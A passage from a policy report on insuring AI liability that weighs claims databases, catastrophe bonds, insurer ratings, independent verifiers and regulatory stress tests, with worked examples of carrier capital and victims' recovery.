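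A database could help regulators notice when a carrier is setting aside too little for claims, as French claims data could have done with CBL, although it would not add capital. To do so, it would have to record what claims eventually cost. An anonymous report written soon after an accident cannot include that figure, so insurers would have to add their own claims data later.

The federal government may ease companies' liability in exchange for disclosure. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that members of President Trump's AI task force recommended this in November. Injured people would lose compensation if the change protected companies from lawsuits, but not if it only protected them from regulators' fines.

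CSIS also proposes a deadline for carriers to declare, for each line of insurance, whether they cover AI, exclude it or leave the question open. This would make it easier for customers to see what they were buying. Even a very large company can be wrong about its cover. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend Meta against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

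However, the declaration could weaken the insurance behind AI liability. CSIS accepts that some carriers would respond with new exclusions. A deployer with silent cover from Chubb might then have to buy a policy from a start-up carrier or go without. Regulators could reduce this risk by first asking for the exposure figures and checking which insurers could replace the large carriers.

### Pools, catastrophe bonds and exclusions

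The AIUC report proposes several sources of money to cover AI catastrophes, including a mutual that developers would own. It also discusses making the rest of the industry pay when one developer's assets run out. Either arrangement would let victims collect from companies that had not failed.

Catastrophe bonds would provide the most secure money. Investors pay cash into a trust when they buy the bond, and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster occurs. Because the trust holds the money from the start, the insurer does not have to rely on investors staying solvent. As with any collateral, the cash is secure only if the trustee is honest. This form of cover is also expensive, which helps explain why catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors would find AI risk especially hard to price because developers know far more about their models than outsiders do.

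The report also advises carriers to exclude shared risks that they cannot currently insure, such as the failure of a model provider. This would protect insurers at claimants' expense, so a law requiring AI insurance would have to specify whether a policy with such an exclusion meets the requirement.

### Ratings, verification and stress tests

Large customers could require a minimum rating for their suppliers' insurers without waiting for a new law. That would screen out some very weak carriers. But Florida's lenient ratings and CBL's A- show that a rating alone is not enough. A rating agency also cannot judge a carrier's worst possible loss without knowing which AI models the carrier's customers use.

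Some states are considering independent verifiers, who would check AI systems against safety standards. Connecticut will license up to five from July 2027 in a voluntary trial. A CSIS paper supports the idea, which came from Fathom, the organization that funded the paper. Verification should help insurers choose customers and set prices, but it adds no money to pay claims. Under an Ohio bill, courts would also presume that a verified system's supplier was not liable for the harms the verifier had checked for. Insurers' finances would then look stronger partly because fewer injured people could win their lawsuits.

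Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would shop for lenient verifiers, as bond issuers shopped for ratings before 2008. CSIS replies that states would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier that depends on developers for its fees would still have a reason to be lenient.

Stress tests deal more directly with shared faults. The AIUC report recommends that Britain's insurance regulator, Lloyd's and the US Federal Insurance Office commission or prompt AI catastrophe scenarios. Trout (2026) also favours such exercises, arguing that insurers price catastrophes fairly well once they know their policies cover them.

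A regulator could tell every carrier to assume that users of one named model will make claims equal to 10% of their policy limits. A carrier with $50 million of capital that has sold $1 billion of limits, 40% of it to users of that model, would have to assume $40 million of claims.

| | Carrier pays | Capital left |
|---|---|---|
| Its reinsurer pays 90% of the $40 million loss | $4 million | $46 million |
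| Its reinsurer pays nothing | $40 million | $10 million |

If 12 similar carriers use the same reinsurer, the reinsurer owes $432 million in total. The carriers might not know that, but a regulator with all their answers could calculate the total and ask whether the reinsurer has the money.

The regulator would not need an accurate probability for this test, which is a great advantage while AI claims are scarce. It would need to know which models a carrier's customers use, and it would have to act on bad results. For example, it could make a carrier that failed raise capital, buy reinsurance from someone else or stop selling to users of that model.

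### The danger of leaving more firms uninsured

The most serious objection to all these rules is that they would raise prices, and weak insurance is often better than none. English regulators and Florida officials worried about this. A thinly capitalized carrier usually pays ordinary accident claims in full, and many AI claims may be ordinary.

The objection can be right, as the hypothetical carrier shows. Its 1,000 customers together cause an average of $10 million of harm a year, half of it through the shared fault. A weak carrier can sell each customer a policy for $10,000, while a strong carrier that sells only AI cover must charge about $34,000. Suppose each customer has $200,000 in assets that victims can collect, and each claim is for $1 million.

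| Insurance available | Firms that buy it | Victims' average recovery per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weak carrier at $10,000 | 1,000 | $6.9 million |
| Strong carrier at $34,000 | 400 | $5.2 million |
| Strong carrier at $34,000 | 800 | $8.4 million |

With the weak carrier, victims of ordinary accidents collect in full, and victims of the shared fault collect about 40% of what they are owed from the carrier and the firms together. The strong carrier always pays the full $1 million on insured claims, but victims of uninsured firms get only $200,000. Victims do better under the strict rule if more than about 62% of firms still buy insurance, but nobody knows how many would.

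The calculation is probably a little too favourable to weak carriers. A large, diversified insurer could charge much less than $34,000. Some uninsured firms would lose customers who insist on proof of insurance, and firms that stopped selling AI products would stop causing harm. But some of those products might be very useful, and a rule that closed hundreds of small companies would help the largest ones.

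Regulators could avoid some of this cost by applying the strict rule only to faults shared by many policyholders. A carrier with $50 million of capital could sell cover freely for ordinary accidents, but it would need more capital or sound reinsurance once the combined limits on its policies for users of any one model passed a set amount. It could stay below that amount by selling to users of different models, but it can spread its policies only so far when three providers have most of the market.

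The same rule would have to apply to surplus lines carriers, risk retention groups and any captive whose policy counts as proof of insurance. If it applied only to admitted carriers, the business would move to the others.
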